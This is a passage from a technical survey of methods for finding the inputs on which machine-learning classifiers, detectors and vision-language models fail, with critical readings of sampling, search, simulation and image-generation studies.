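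2. Propose a new input, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise:

$$\tilde x = x_t - \eta \nabla G(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\varepsilon$$

3. Accept the proposal with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{e^{-G(\tilde x)/\tau}\, q(x_t \mid \tilde x)}{e^{-G(x_t)/\tau}\, q(\tilde x \mid x_t)}\right\}, \qquad q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x + \eta\nabla G(x)\rVert^2}{4\eta\tau}\right)$$

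4. If the proposal is rejected, record the old input again, and repeat.

The third step corrects the error from moving in finite steps. Here $q$ is the probability density of proposing one input from another. The formula for $q$ in the paper's appendix has $\tau$ where the step size belongs, and the version above corrects this.

For example, suppose $G(x) = (2x-1)^2$, $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and the sampler starts at $x = 2$. The gradient is $4(2x-1) = 12$, so the downhill step leads to 1.88. If the noise is $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the proposal is about 1.81. $G$ falls from 9 to 6.86, and the fraction in the acceptance formula is about 1.09, so the sampler accepts the proposal. After many steps, it stays mostly near 0.5 and occasionally moves away.

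The tester discards the early part of the chain, the burn-in, because it still depends on the starting point. She may also keep only every tenth sample, since neighbouring samples are similar. Running several chains from different starts shows whether they reach the same regions. Kıral and his co-authors ran four chains in their FICO experiments. They report R-hat, a statistic that equals 1 when the chains agree completely, for one of these experiments, where it averaged 1.05.

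The output of tree models such as XGBoost is constant over small regions, so the gradient is zero and the proposals become a random walk. To fix this, Kıral and his co-authors estimate a smoothed gradient by evaluating $G$ at several randomly shifted copies of the input, but they still use the original $G$ to accept or reject proposals. To save computation, they treat the smoothed gradient as equal at the old and new inputs. They argue that this leaves the final distribution unchanged, but the acceptance step guarantees that only if it uses the true proposal probabilities, so it is safer to regard the results as approximate.

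The running time depends mainly on how long it takes to produce one input. To contrast the two credit models, Kıral and his co-authors ran four chains of 20,000 steps and kept 6,000 samples, equivalent to about 3,780 independent ones. They report that all their experiments finished within minutes on a laptop. Booth and her co-authors rendered a CLEVR scene at each step, which took 3.75 seconds on a 2016 graphics card, and they stopped after 500 samples, or about half an hour. At that speed, the 80,000 steps in Kıral's four chains would take about three and a half days. If people have to label the results, their time may limit the search long before computing time does.

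### The price of staying close to a real case

The objective $(2x-1)^2$ has a simple interpretation. Suppose a regression model predicts $2x$ from a single feature $x$, and the tester wants inputs for which it predicts 1. With $\tau = 1$,

$$p^*(x) \propto e^{-(2x-1)^2} = e^{-4(x-0.5)^2}$$

which is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1/8. The average sample is exactly what she asked for.

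Now suppose the nearest real case has $x = 2$, and she adds the penalty $(x-2)^2$ to keep the samples near it. Completing the square gives

$$(2x-1)^2 + (x-2)^2 = 5(x-0.8)^2 + 1.8$$

The constant drops out, leaving a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 1/10. The penalty makes the samples more plausible, because they are closer to the real case, and slightly less varied. But they are a worse answer to the question, because the model's average prediction for them is 1.6 instead of 1.

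Lowering the temperature doesn't help. At $\tau = 0.1$ the variance falls to 1/100, but the mean stays at 0.8, so the samples only cluster more tightly around the same compromise. The mean depends on the weight of the penalty. If she multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$, the mean becomes $(2 + 2\lambda)/(4 + \lambda)$, which is 0.54 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.57 for $\lambda = 10$. A weak penalty allows inputs that could never occur, while a strong one produces near copies of a real case that lack the property she was looking for. She should check $\ell$ and $R$ separately on the generated samples, because a low total can hide a bad value of either.

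A similar pull can arise without a penalty. Kıral and his co-authors also let $G$ average over many plausible parameter values instead of using one fitted set. For linear regression they solve this case exactly. If $\bar y$ is the average prediction on the training data, $V$ is the variance of those predictions and $y'$ is the requested output, their formula implies that the average generated input has the prediction

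$$\bar y + \frac{V}{V + \tau}\,(y' - \bar y)$$

When $\tau$ equals $V$, the samples move only halfway toward the requested output. Far from the training data, the plausible parameter values give conflicting predictions, which raises $G$ there.

### Questions about credit, houses and digits

Kıral and his co-authors use the framework for three main kinds of query. The earlier search for applicants near the decision boundary was a prediction-risky query. A parameter-sensitive query looks for inputs whose label would flip if the model's parameters were slightly different. For a model with two labels, 0 and 1, its objective is

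$$G(x) = \int \ell\big(y_\theta(x),\, 1 - y_{\theta^*}(x)\big)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta + R(x)$$

where $y_{\theta^*}$ is the trained model's decision and $q(\theta)$ is a distribution of nearby parameter values. $G$ is low when the altered models tend to reverse the decision. A model-contrasting query replaces the altered models with a single rival and looks for inputs on which the two give opposite labels.

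The FICO data contain 10,459 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features. Besides the concentration of long credit histories, the prediction-risky applicants, who lie near the boundary, had a sharper peak near zero late payments than the real applicants. They had also made few recent applications for credit, while the parameter-sensitive applicants covered a wider range. The two queries therefore identify different kinds of applicants for whom the network is unstable.

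The logistic regression and XGBoost agreed on 94.5% of test cases but disagreed on 90.1% of the cases that the model-contrasting query generated (an earlier version of the paper reported 100%). The query searches for disagreement, so the 90.1% measures how well the search worked, not how often the models would differ on real applicants. Still, the result shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy and test decisions can behave very differently on other inputs, which a bank would want to know before replacing one with the other.

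For regression, the researchers compared a linear model with a support vector regression on 535 house sales. The two predicted similar prices for the test houses but diverged on generated houses, especially those with more bathrooms and storeys. Most of the generated houses also had hot-water heating and air conditioning. Some of these houses may be unlike any in the data, which would give both models little basis for predicting a price.

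One experiment on MNIST compared a convolutional network with a simpler network by searching through a decoder's ten variables for pictures that one network would read as a 0 and the other as a 1. Many of the resulting pictures are shapeless figures with features of both digits. A person couldn't give such a picture a correct label, so the disagreement may not be an error by either network.

An earlier version of the paper also tested a logistic regression that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, using US census records from the Adult dataset. Kıral and his co-authors started with the record of a Black woman from Latin America whom the model predicted to earn less than that, and generated similar records that it classified as above the threshold. Most of the generated records were of men, and the region had often changed to Western Europe. The researchers took this as a sign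 of possible bias.

The model's coefficients were −1.375 for female and −1.243 for male, so changing only sex from female to male raises the log-odds by 0.132. With a threshold of one half, this changes the prediction only for women whose predicted probability was between about 46.7% and 50%. The model fails on these women if the criterion is that sex must never change the prediction. If the criterion is based on actual earnings, judging these predictions requires data on what comparable people earn. The generated samples correctly showed the direction of the effect, but the number of men among them is a poor measure of its size because the search changed several features at once. The latest version of the paper omits this experiment.

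### When a lead becomes a failure

A predicted default risk of 50% may be accurate for an applicant, and if half of all such applicants default, the model is well calibrated at that risk level. A decision that flips after a small change in the parameters may have been right or wrong before the change. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong if a correct label exists, but the disagreement doesn't identify which. An oracle is needed to determine which of these samples are failures.

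For the credit models, the tester could find real applicants who resemble the generated ones and whose repayment records are known. If XGBoost is right about nearly all of them, she has found a weakness of the logistic regression. If there are no such applicants, the disagreement may never matter in practice.

Kıral and his co-authors took one lead further in an experiment with ResNet-50, the photograph classifier from the trojan experiments. They generated images that the network labels "goldfish" and noticed orange in all of them. To test whether the network relies on colour, they altered 50 real validation photographs of each of several animals and vegetables, and counted how many the network still labelled correctly:

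| Photographs | Unaltered | Greyscale | Red and blue swapped | Green and blue swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 48 | 34 | 31 | 46 |
| Snail | 45 | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| Zebra | 48 | 48 | 48 | 49 |

The network stopped recognising 14 goldfish but only one snail when the colour was removed, which supports the hypothesis. Whether the 14 are failures depends on the criterion. Orange is legitimate evidence for a goldfish, and a person might also be unsure whether a grey one is a goldfish or another small fish. The tester could count them as failures if the network must work with a black-and-white camera and people can still identify the fish.

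The zebra result is easier to over-interpret. Kıral and his co-authors suggest that the network relies on black and white rather than, for example, green grass. The test rules out dependence on the grass's colour, but the network could still rely on its texture, which remains in a greyscale photograph.

### Starting from a data distribution

BAYES-TREX makes plausibility part of the search from the beginning. The tester supplies a data distribution $p(x)$ and a target confidence $c$, and the method draws inputs from that distribution on condition that the classifier's confidence is $c$. An exact condition would be nearly impossible to hit by random steps, so Booth and her co-authors allow a small deviation $\sigma$. In the simplest case, with a single confidence score, they sample from

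$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{(f(x) - c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They set $\sigma = 0.05$. If the target is 1, an input with confidence 0.9 then has 14% of the weight of an equally common input with confidence 1. The formula is a Gibbs distribution with $\tau = 1$ and

$$G(x) = \frac{(f(x) - c)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log p(x)$$

The two approaches therefore have the same mathematical form. In BAYES-TREX, the data distribution replaces the penalty, so rare inputs must match the target confidence more closely.

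The choice of distribution can also solve the oracle problem. If the tester leaves a class out of the distribution and then searches for inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to that class, every result is an error. Booth and her co-authors left spheres out of the CLEVR scenes and found a scene that the classifier was 97.1% confident contained one. When they deleted a small red cylinder from that scene, the confidence fell to 0.1%. They also found scenes without cylinders in which the classifier confidently counted two, an error it had not made on the 15,000 test images.

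The method is less reliable when the distribution comes from a generator trained on images. Booth and her co-authors trained one on all the MNIST digits except the target class. Because MNIST contains some mislabelled digits, such a generator may still occasionally produce the excluded class, so somebody has to look at the results.

A failed search can also be informative if the tester knows why it failed. With a generator that drew sharp digits, BAYES-TREX rarely found images on which the classifier was evenly split between two labels. Either the sampler was stuck or such images hardly existed. Booth and her co-authors trained a second classifier to be evenly split, and the sampler succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried. They concluded that the original classifier is rarely undecided about sharp images. Repeating a search on a model trained to have the failure is a useful control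 when the search finds nothing, though it can't prove that no failures exist. Booth and her co-authors warn that users may trust a model too much because the method found nothing.

They also compared two digit classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers. One had been adapted to handwritten digits using unlabelled examples, which raised its accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%. On 100 generated images for which each classifier was highly confident, the adapted one was right 72 times and the other 80 times. That gap could be due to chance, but the adapted classifier was wrong on all ten images it confidently read as a 1. This suggests a specific failure mode, which would need checking on real digits because successive samples from one chain can be near duplicates.

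In 2021, Booth and her co-authors considered sampling with high-dimensional generators an open problem. Kıral and his co-authors have since produced 256-by-256-pixel images for ResNet-50 by starting at a low resolution and increasing it in stages. Each stage starts from the previous result, which keeps the image coherent. They demonstrate the method on goldfish and snails, and it is not yet clear how widely it works.

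### A prober that works without labels

Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, try to avoid using an oracle during the search. They train a small network, the prober, to predict from a classifier's activations whether the classifier's answer is right (a "hit") or wrong (a "miss"). The prober is a probe in the second sense of the word, but they use it to generate inputs. When the prober marks an image as a miss, they search a generator's variables for a similar image that the prober would mark as a hit. The difference between the two images shows what may have caused the error.

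The prober needs no labels in use, but training it requires labelled images to identify the classifier's misses. Its high accuracy is also misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, the prober was right 92.3% of the time, but always answering "hit" would have been right 92.9% of the time, because that was the classifier's own accuracy on the test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the prober scored 84.1% against the classifier's 79.6%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 69% of the errors.

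Joung and colleagues found that the prober marks answers as misses mainly when the classifier is uncertain, so it will tend to overlook confident errors, which are the ones a user most needs help with. Joung and colleagues do not report whether the prober detects errors better than the classifier's own confidence, which is available without extra training.

They tested the generated images only on MNIST. The classifier had already labelled 25% of the test images marked as misses correctly. After the search altered the marked images, the classifier labelled 90% of them correctly, judged by the original labels, and 86.7% of the real misses. These percentages would fit a sample as small as 20 images. The search also moves away from failure, towards inputs the classifier handles well. It can suggest that a stray stroke made a 4 look like a 9, but to check this, a tester would still have to add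 that stroke to other 4s and count the errors.

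## Searching for failing images through transformations and scenes

Like the stray stroke on a 4, a rotation or a change in lighting, pose or position is easy to name and to repeat on other pictures. A search over a few named factors can only find failures that those factors cause, but each failure comes with a description, such as "darkened and tilted by 15 degrees", that lets others reproduce it.

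### Grid, random and guided searches

A grid search tries every combination of factor levels. Three factors with five levels each give 5³ = 125 settings, six factors give 15,625, and fourteen give about 6.1 billion. A grid also leaves gaps between its levels. If a classifier fails only at tilts between 11 and 14 degrees, a grid with steps of 5 degrees will miss the failure.

Random search draws a fresh value for every factor in each test. Its 125 tests cover 125 different tilts, compared with five in the grid, which helps if tilt matters and the other factors don't. The tester can also calculate the chance of missing a failing region. If the region fills a share $p$ of the settings, $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a region that fills 1% of the settings, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is about 5%.

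Guided searches use earlier results to pick the next test. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for each untried setting, and the search favours settings where either is high. In reinforcement learning, a second network (the agent) chooses the changes and receives a reward when the tested model fails, so it learns which changes cause failures.

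| Search | Cost | Coverage | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Multiplies with every added factor | Complete at the chosen levels, nothing in between | Its answers |
| Random | Whatever the tester can afford | Even on average, but small regions can slip through | Its answers |
| Bayesian | Fewer runs of the model, plus the work of fitting the surrogate | Concentrates on promising settings, with some tests in unfamiliar ones | A graded score, such as its confidence |
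| Reinforcement learning | Many runs to train the agent, which can then choose changes for new images | Concentrates on whatever earns the reward | Its answers, usually with a graded score |

A grid search takes less computation if the tester starts with coarse steps. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes such a search in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car approaches a stop sign while the experimenters vary the weather and partly hide the sign behind other objects. They compare each run with a fixed control scene, so they can attribute a change in the output to the factor they altered. A second round uses finer steps for the weather settings that most affected the spread of the predictions.

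*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that the same transformation causes very different numbers of failures in different image categories. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across categories was close to 300 failures or more for several transformations, including shearing and brightness changes. An average over all categories could therefore hide a transformation that causes few failures in most categories but many in one.

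### A learned search over 125 transformations

In 2024, Sagar and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a set of image transformations small enough for a grid search. They rotated ImageNet photographs in steps of 5°, darkened them in steps of 0.1 and changed their saturation in steps of 0.05, which gave 125 combinations. They tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2 Large, the newest of which dates from 2021.

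Their score-gap definition of failure also includes a set of conditions $C$. In full, a model fails under $C$ if

$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\, m(y) \mid C\big) > \epsilon$$

Here $m$ scores the human-specified output $y_{\text{human}}$ and the model's output $y$, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. For the image classifiers, $C$ is the combination of transformations and $y_{\text{human}}$ is the photograph's original label, so a failure is a wrong label on an altered photograph.

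The agent is a deep Q-network. It looks at a photograph $s$ and estimates, for each possible alteration $a$, a value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward it expects to follow. The reward depends on the classifier's confidence $k$ in its chosen label:

$$R = \begin{cases} K \ln\dfrac{k}{1-k+c} & \text{if the label is wrong} \\[2mm] -1 & \text{if the label is right} \end{cases}$$

$K$ is a scaling factor and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $K = 1$, the agent's reward is about 2.2 for an error made with 90% confidence, 0 at 50%, and about −1.4 at 20%, which is worse than finding no error. The search therefore favors confident errors and may neglect transformations that make the classifier misclassify with low confidence.

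In the broad search, each action is a complete combination of the three transformations, so the agent can jump anywhere in the space. Once somebody has picked an area to inspect, the local search starts from a known setting and changes it in small fixed steps. It updates its estimates with the standard rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

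where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the newly altered image, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The local reward also subtracts 5 for every step, which pushes the agent to reach a failure quickly. If it starts from the unaltered photograph, the result shows how much change the classifier tolerates. The agent mostly chose strong darkening with little rotation or change of saturation, so darkness seems to have done the most damage.

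The broad search reported many more failures than random search:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Failures, random search | Failures, learned search | Entropy, random search | Entropy, learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 33 | 499 | 6.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 22 | 153 | 6.79 | 5.88 |
| EfficientNetV2 Large | 85.8% | 13 | 109 | 6.79 | 5.99 |

Sagar and colleagues present the lower entropy as an advantage because it indicates greater certainty about the failures found, but it also means that the search is less spread out. The figures are consistent with entropy measured in bits over the 125 combinations, which has a maximum of 6.97. If so, random search on AlexNet was as spread out as an even choice among 121 combinations, and the learned search as an even choice among only 52. Many of the 499 failures may come from repeated visits to the same region.

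Another problem with the comparison is that, according to the paper's appendix, random search and the other baselines choose among ImageNet classes, whereas the agent chooses among transformations. The paper also doesn't report how many steps produced the counts. If it was 1,000, as in the paper's timing comparison, random search found errors in 3.3% of its tests on AlexNet, a network that mislabels over 40% of ordinary photographs. Either the budgets differed or the count omits many errors, so the ratio of 499 to 33 doesn't measure how much more efficient the learned search is.

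A grid search would have been better for a space of only 125 combinations. Random search on ResNet-50 took 25.6 seconds for 1,000 steps, and the learned search took 40.2. At random search's speed, testing every combination on 100 photographs would take a little over five minutes and would give a failure rate for each combination. The case for learning is stronger in larger spaces. The researchers extended their tests to 15,625 actions, and a grid search over those on the same 100 photographs would take about 11 hours.

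After the search, a person looks at a three-dimensional plot of the results, in which colour shows how strongly the agent favours a combination and size shows how consistent that preference is. She then picks one to four failures to correct, and can use knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, if rain and snow impair a car's detector equally but the car will only drive in a tropical city, she can ignore the snow.

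Sagar and colleagues repaired a classifier by training only its final layer, at a low learning rate, to preserve the rest of its behaviour. In ResNet-50 this layer holds about 8% of the parameters. The search found fewer failures after the repair, though the difference was smallest for EfficientNet, the most accurate of the three classifiers. The selected transformation caused fewer errors, but new, lower peaks in errors appeared at other transformations. The researchers suggest these may be unlikely to occur in practice, and a user who objects to them can repeat the procedure. On AlexNet the agent's total reward rose after the repair, which they attribute to the network failing nearly everywhere.

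### Built scenes and error tables

Rotating or darkening a photograph can't move a car within the scene, so testing different positions requires a program that builds the scene. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes one that pasted pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. Fourteen numbers controlled each image, setting properties such as the background, the cars and their positions, the brightness and the contrast. Because the program placed the cars, it also supplied the correct labels.

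The model was squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. On 750 random scenes, about 98% of its boxes matched a real car (precision), and it found about 98% of the cars (recall). A scene counted as a failure if precision or recall fell below 75%.

The program recorded each failure as a row in an error table, with columns for features such as the car model, the surroundings, the brightness and the car's position. Dreossi and colleagues analysed ordered and unordered features separately. For unordered features, such as the car model, they counted which combinations occurred most often. A forest road with a white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it appeared in 13 of 500 failures. They concluded that the model does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

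The table doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because it contains only failures. Thirteen failures would be damning if the program had built 14 such scenes, but unremarkable if it had built several thousand. Testers should therefore log successes too, which takes almost no extra effort.

For ordered features, such as brightness, the paper computed the first principal component, the direction in which the failures vary most. In one analysis, a car's sideways position had the largest weight, 0.74. This result is also hard to interpret without the successes for comparison. The paper first says a large weight means the feature makes no difference to the failure, but then treats large weights as evidence that the model is sensitive to those features.

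Random sampling found 103 failures in 10,000 tries. Restricting the search to the cars, backgrounds and other features identified in the error table raised that to 329. But sampling with a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws, found 287 without using any earlier results. Spacing the samples evenly was therefore enough to get most of the improvement. The error-table search also relied on failures that random sampling had already found, and the 10,000 tries don't include those used to find them.

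The number of tries can also be a poor guide to search time. In a separate comparison, random sampling took 30 seconds on average to find a failure, while the Halton sequence took 92 seconds. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the difference to extra iterations, which is hard to reconcile with the Halton sequence's higher success rate per try.

They then added 250 failing scenes from the error-table search to the detector's training data and retrained it. On a mixed set of difficult scenes, precision rose from 64% to 77% and recall from 76% to 88%, about as good as adding 750 failures from random sampling. In another experiment, they alternated random search and retraining. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance, which is reasonable for this generator.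 The training and test scenes came from the same program, though, so the results don't show how well the detector would do on a real road.

Recent work keeps this design but uses more capable simulators. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) introduces ISU-Test, which tests models that take an image and answer in words. A scene is again a list of features, such as whether a seat belt is on and whether there is a baby or luggage in the car. The simulator builds a population of scenes, an oracle checks the model's description against the list, and a fitness function scores each scene to guide the choice of new ones. The tester still has to choose the features.

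*MAPS* (2026) presents a dataset of objects rendered in the 3D program Blender. For each object, it searches nine scene parameters for a setting in which a classifier recognises the object, rather than one in which it fails. It uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. This search is a useful control, since a classifier may fail on a rendered chair only because the chair is badly modelled. If the classifier recognises the chair from one angle, a failure from another is more likely to be due to the angle.

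### A Bayesian search inside one image

Sagar and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, and found that it tended to get stuck at one local solution and coped badly with discrete choices. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, had more success with a method that searches a small continuous space. Their tool, BayesWarp, adds values to the pixels in selected parts of an image:

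1. It computes a saliency map for a correctly classified image and keeps the top 10% of the pixels.
2. It draws boxes around clusters of these pixels and merges nearby boxes, up to 60% of the image.
3. It lays a coarse grid over the selected region, 4 by 4 for ImageNet, and searches over the amounts to add in each cell.
4. It picks a rival class as a target, starting with the one the model considers most likely, and draws 32 candidate changes. It tests the candidate with the highest $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the surrogate's prediction, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $\kappa = 1$.
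5. It updates the surrogate and repeats. When the budget for one rival class runs out, it moves on to the next.

Suppose the surrogate predicts −0.3 for one candidate with an uncertainty of 0.05, and −0.4 for another with an uncertainty of 0.3. The second has the worse prediction, but BayesWarp tests it because its prediction and uncertainty add up to −0.1, compared with −0.25 for the first. Adding the uncertainty keeps the method from following one promising direction for too long.

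The objective is simpler than it looks. Duan and colleagues define it as

$$f = \lambda\, p_t - (1-\lambda)\, p_o, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_o}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's confidence in the target class and $p_o$ its confidence in the original class. They describe $\lambda$ as a weight that adapts as the search proceeds. Substituting it into the first formula gives $f = p_t - p_o$, so the adaptive weighting cancels out and the search just maximises the target's lead.

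They tested six networks, with 100 starting images per dataset and a budget of 10,000 changes per image. On ResNet-50, the best version changed the prediction for every starting image and reached 763 wrong classes. When they replaced the Bayesian step with random sampling, only 5% of the images produced a failure, and the number of wrong classes fell to 23. Without the saliency step, 52% of the images produced a failure. Saliency maps seem to be good at guiding a search for failures, although they were poor at flagging wrong decisions on chest X-rays.

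The random version found 5.00% as many failures as the full method on each of the six networks, from a small digit classifier to ResNet-50. Such close agreement would be surprising in six separate experiments, so the size of the full method's advantage needs independent replication.

BayesWarp counts any change from the original prediction as a failure, without checking whether the original label still fits. As a partial check, Duan and colleagues compared each altered image with its original using CLIP, a network that measures how similar two images are in content. About 71% of the failures scored at least 0.8 and 7% scored below 0.6, but a high similarity doesn't guarantee the same label. The search also continues after the first changed prediction, so the failure count can include many near copies. The main drawback for a tester is that the output is a pattern of lighter and darker patches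 specific to one image. It shows that the decision is unstable for that image, but doesn't identify a condition to test on others. The method also needs the tested network's gradients to compute the saliency maps.

### Why tiny perturbations answer a different question

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often too small to see, that somebody computes to make a model fail. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known way to produce one, is

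$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss for the correct label $y$. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and a great many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the output.

An attack searches for any change within a size limit that makes the model fail on a given image, and finding one is enough. Searching over named factors instead identifies the conditions under which the model fails often, which requires many images. An attack is the right test if somebody has a motive to tamper with the input, such as a fraudster altering a scanned cheque. It reveals little about how the model handles dusk or a tilted camera, because ordinary conditions don't shift every pixel in the direction that most harms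 the model's output.

Training a classifier to resist adversarial attacks doesn't necessarily protect it against other image transformations either. Sagar and colleagues trained a classifier on images made with the fast gradient sign method, then searched again for transformations that made it fail. It had become more robust to small transformations but still failed under stronger combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation.

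Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, using 10,000 generated images from each. Further training on BayesWarp's images raised ResNet-50's test accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, while AutoAttack's images lowered it by 1.64. AutoAttack's images were also much further from the original data on a standard measure of image statistics. These results don't count against AutoAttack as an attack, since it isn't designed to produce training data, but they suggest that a tester can't simply substitute an attack for a search.

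### A search that varies the question

With a model that answers questions about images, a tester can leave the photograph alone and vary the question. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one such model, the questioner, to find questions that another gets wrong. A third model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The reward is

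$$R = a\,(\delta_{\text{sem}} + \delta_{\text{lex}})\,V\,(1-C) - b\,(1-V)$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid question and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer, and otherwise both are 0. The questioner earns a positive reward only for a valid question with a wrong answer. The reward is larger if the question differs in meaning from earlier successful ones about the same image ($\delta_{\text{sem}}$) and starts with less common words ($\delta_{\text{lex}}$). The constants $a$ and $b$ set the size of the reward and of the penalty for invalid questions.

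On 1,000 photographs, the tested model got 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrong, compared with 39.9% for questions from the best method without reinforcement learning and 32.2% for those from the untrained questioner. Training also raised the number of distinct skills that the questions required, such as detecting damage or comparing parts, from 109 to 126, counting only skills involved in more than 20 questions. The paper's conclusion reports these counts as numbers of failures, with the untrained questioner as the best baseline.

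A failure rate should be read alongside a measure of variety, as an experiment by Jain and colleagues shows. When they removed both diversity terms from the reward, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, the highest of their searches, but the number of skills fell to 108. The questioner had learned to repeat a few templates that worked, such as questions beginning "How many". *FuzzingRL* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with fuzzing, the software-testing practice of trying many mutated inputs, and reports that the tested model's accuracy keeps falling over successive rounds. Testers should check whether such a decline comes from the same kind of repetition.

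The judge is another source of error. For the final figures, Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, which they had not used in training, and human annotators agreed with 75% of its verdicts on whether an answer was wrong. They consider this strong agreement and say their human study confirms the improvement. But the gap between 47.6% and 39.9% is small compared with the rate of disagreement, so having people judge a sample of answers from each method would be safer.

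The failure rate also depends on which questioner generates the questions. A larger and newer model got 29.4% of the original questioner's valid questions wrong. When Jain and colleagues trained a larger questioner against that model, the model got 39.0% of the new questioner's valid questions wrong. Neither figure measures the model's error rate on users' questions.

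## Generating failing images from descriptions

Since 2022, researchers have obtained test images by describing a condition in a sentence, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. Rotating a photograph can't produce that image, and a simulator can render it only if somebody has programmed the snow. With descriptions, the search for failures can cover almost anything a person can put into words. But the images only roughly match the descriptions. They come from another model or from the web, and their faults can be mistaken for faults of the model under test.

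### From a sentence to a test

The search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a condition in words, such as "a fly on a flower".
2. Generate, edit or retrieve images that meet it.
3. Run the model on them and count the failures.
4. Compare the failure rate with the rate on plain images of the same object, then refine the condition or drop it.

A text-to-image model generates the images from the descriptions. Most such models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided at each step by the text. Different starting noise produces a different image, so one description, such as "a fly on a flower", can yield thousands of images. The description also supplies the correct label for each image, as long as the image matches it.

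Retrieving images takes an image-text embedding. The best known is CLIP, the network that served earlier to compare altered images with their originals. It has one part for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. Training makes the vector $u$ of an image and the vector $v$ of its caption point in similar directions, as measured by

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

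A tester can use this number to find the photographs that best fit a sentence, or the sentence that best fits a photograph.

Retrieval provides real photographs, but only of scenes someone has photographed, and a person usually has to judge the model's answers. Generated images can show rarer scenes, but two prompts that differ by one phrase may produce images that differ in many other ways. Editing changes one attribute and keeps most of the image fixed, so it is the best of the three methods for finding what causes a failure.

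### Captioning the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built the whole search from existing models. Imagen generated the images and Flamingo, a captioning model, described them. For a label $y$, they looked for a description $z$ such that

$$P(f(x) \neq y \mid z, y) > P(f(x) \neq y \mid y)$$

In words, the classifier $f$ fails more often on flies that fit the description than on flies in general. This is the definition of a failure mode, except that the images come from the generator instead of the real world.

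"Discovering Bugs in Vision Models Using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning" generated images from prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong, ignoring confusions between closely related classes. It grouped these failures by predicted label and visual similarity, and used Flamingo to caption each group. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. It then generated new images from the caption and measured the failure rate. Testing each part of the caption separately showed that the flower was the part that mattered for flies.

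| Object | Added condition | Failure rate, without and with the condition | Specific mistake | Its rate, without and with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11%, 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022%, 0.0032% |
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48%, 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014%, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93%, 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047%, 1.73% |

The classifier labeled fewer than one in a hundred flies on flowers "bee", but this was still 497 times the rate for plain images of flies. The multiple is large mainly because the classifier almost never made this mistake on plain images. Wiles and colleagues had to generate 9.1 million images of Persian cats to find 20 that the classifier took for snow leopards.

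On real ImageNet test photographs, the classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish, which are much higher rates than on the generated images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces unusually typical examples. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails in practice.

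To check that the failures weren't specific to Imagen, they generated 30 images per prompt with DALL·E 2, another text-to-image model. The classifier mistook nine of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the plain flies. They also collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. In these, "bee" errors rose from zero to two when the flies were on flowers, and "chainlink fence" errors rose from zero to four when the crayfish were in nets. Errors rose in all three comparisons, but two errors in 30 could easily be chance.

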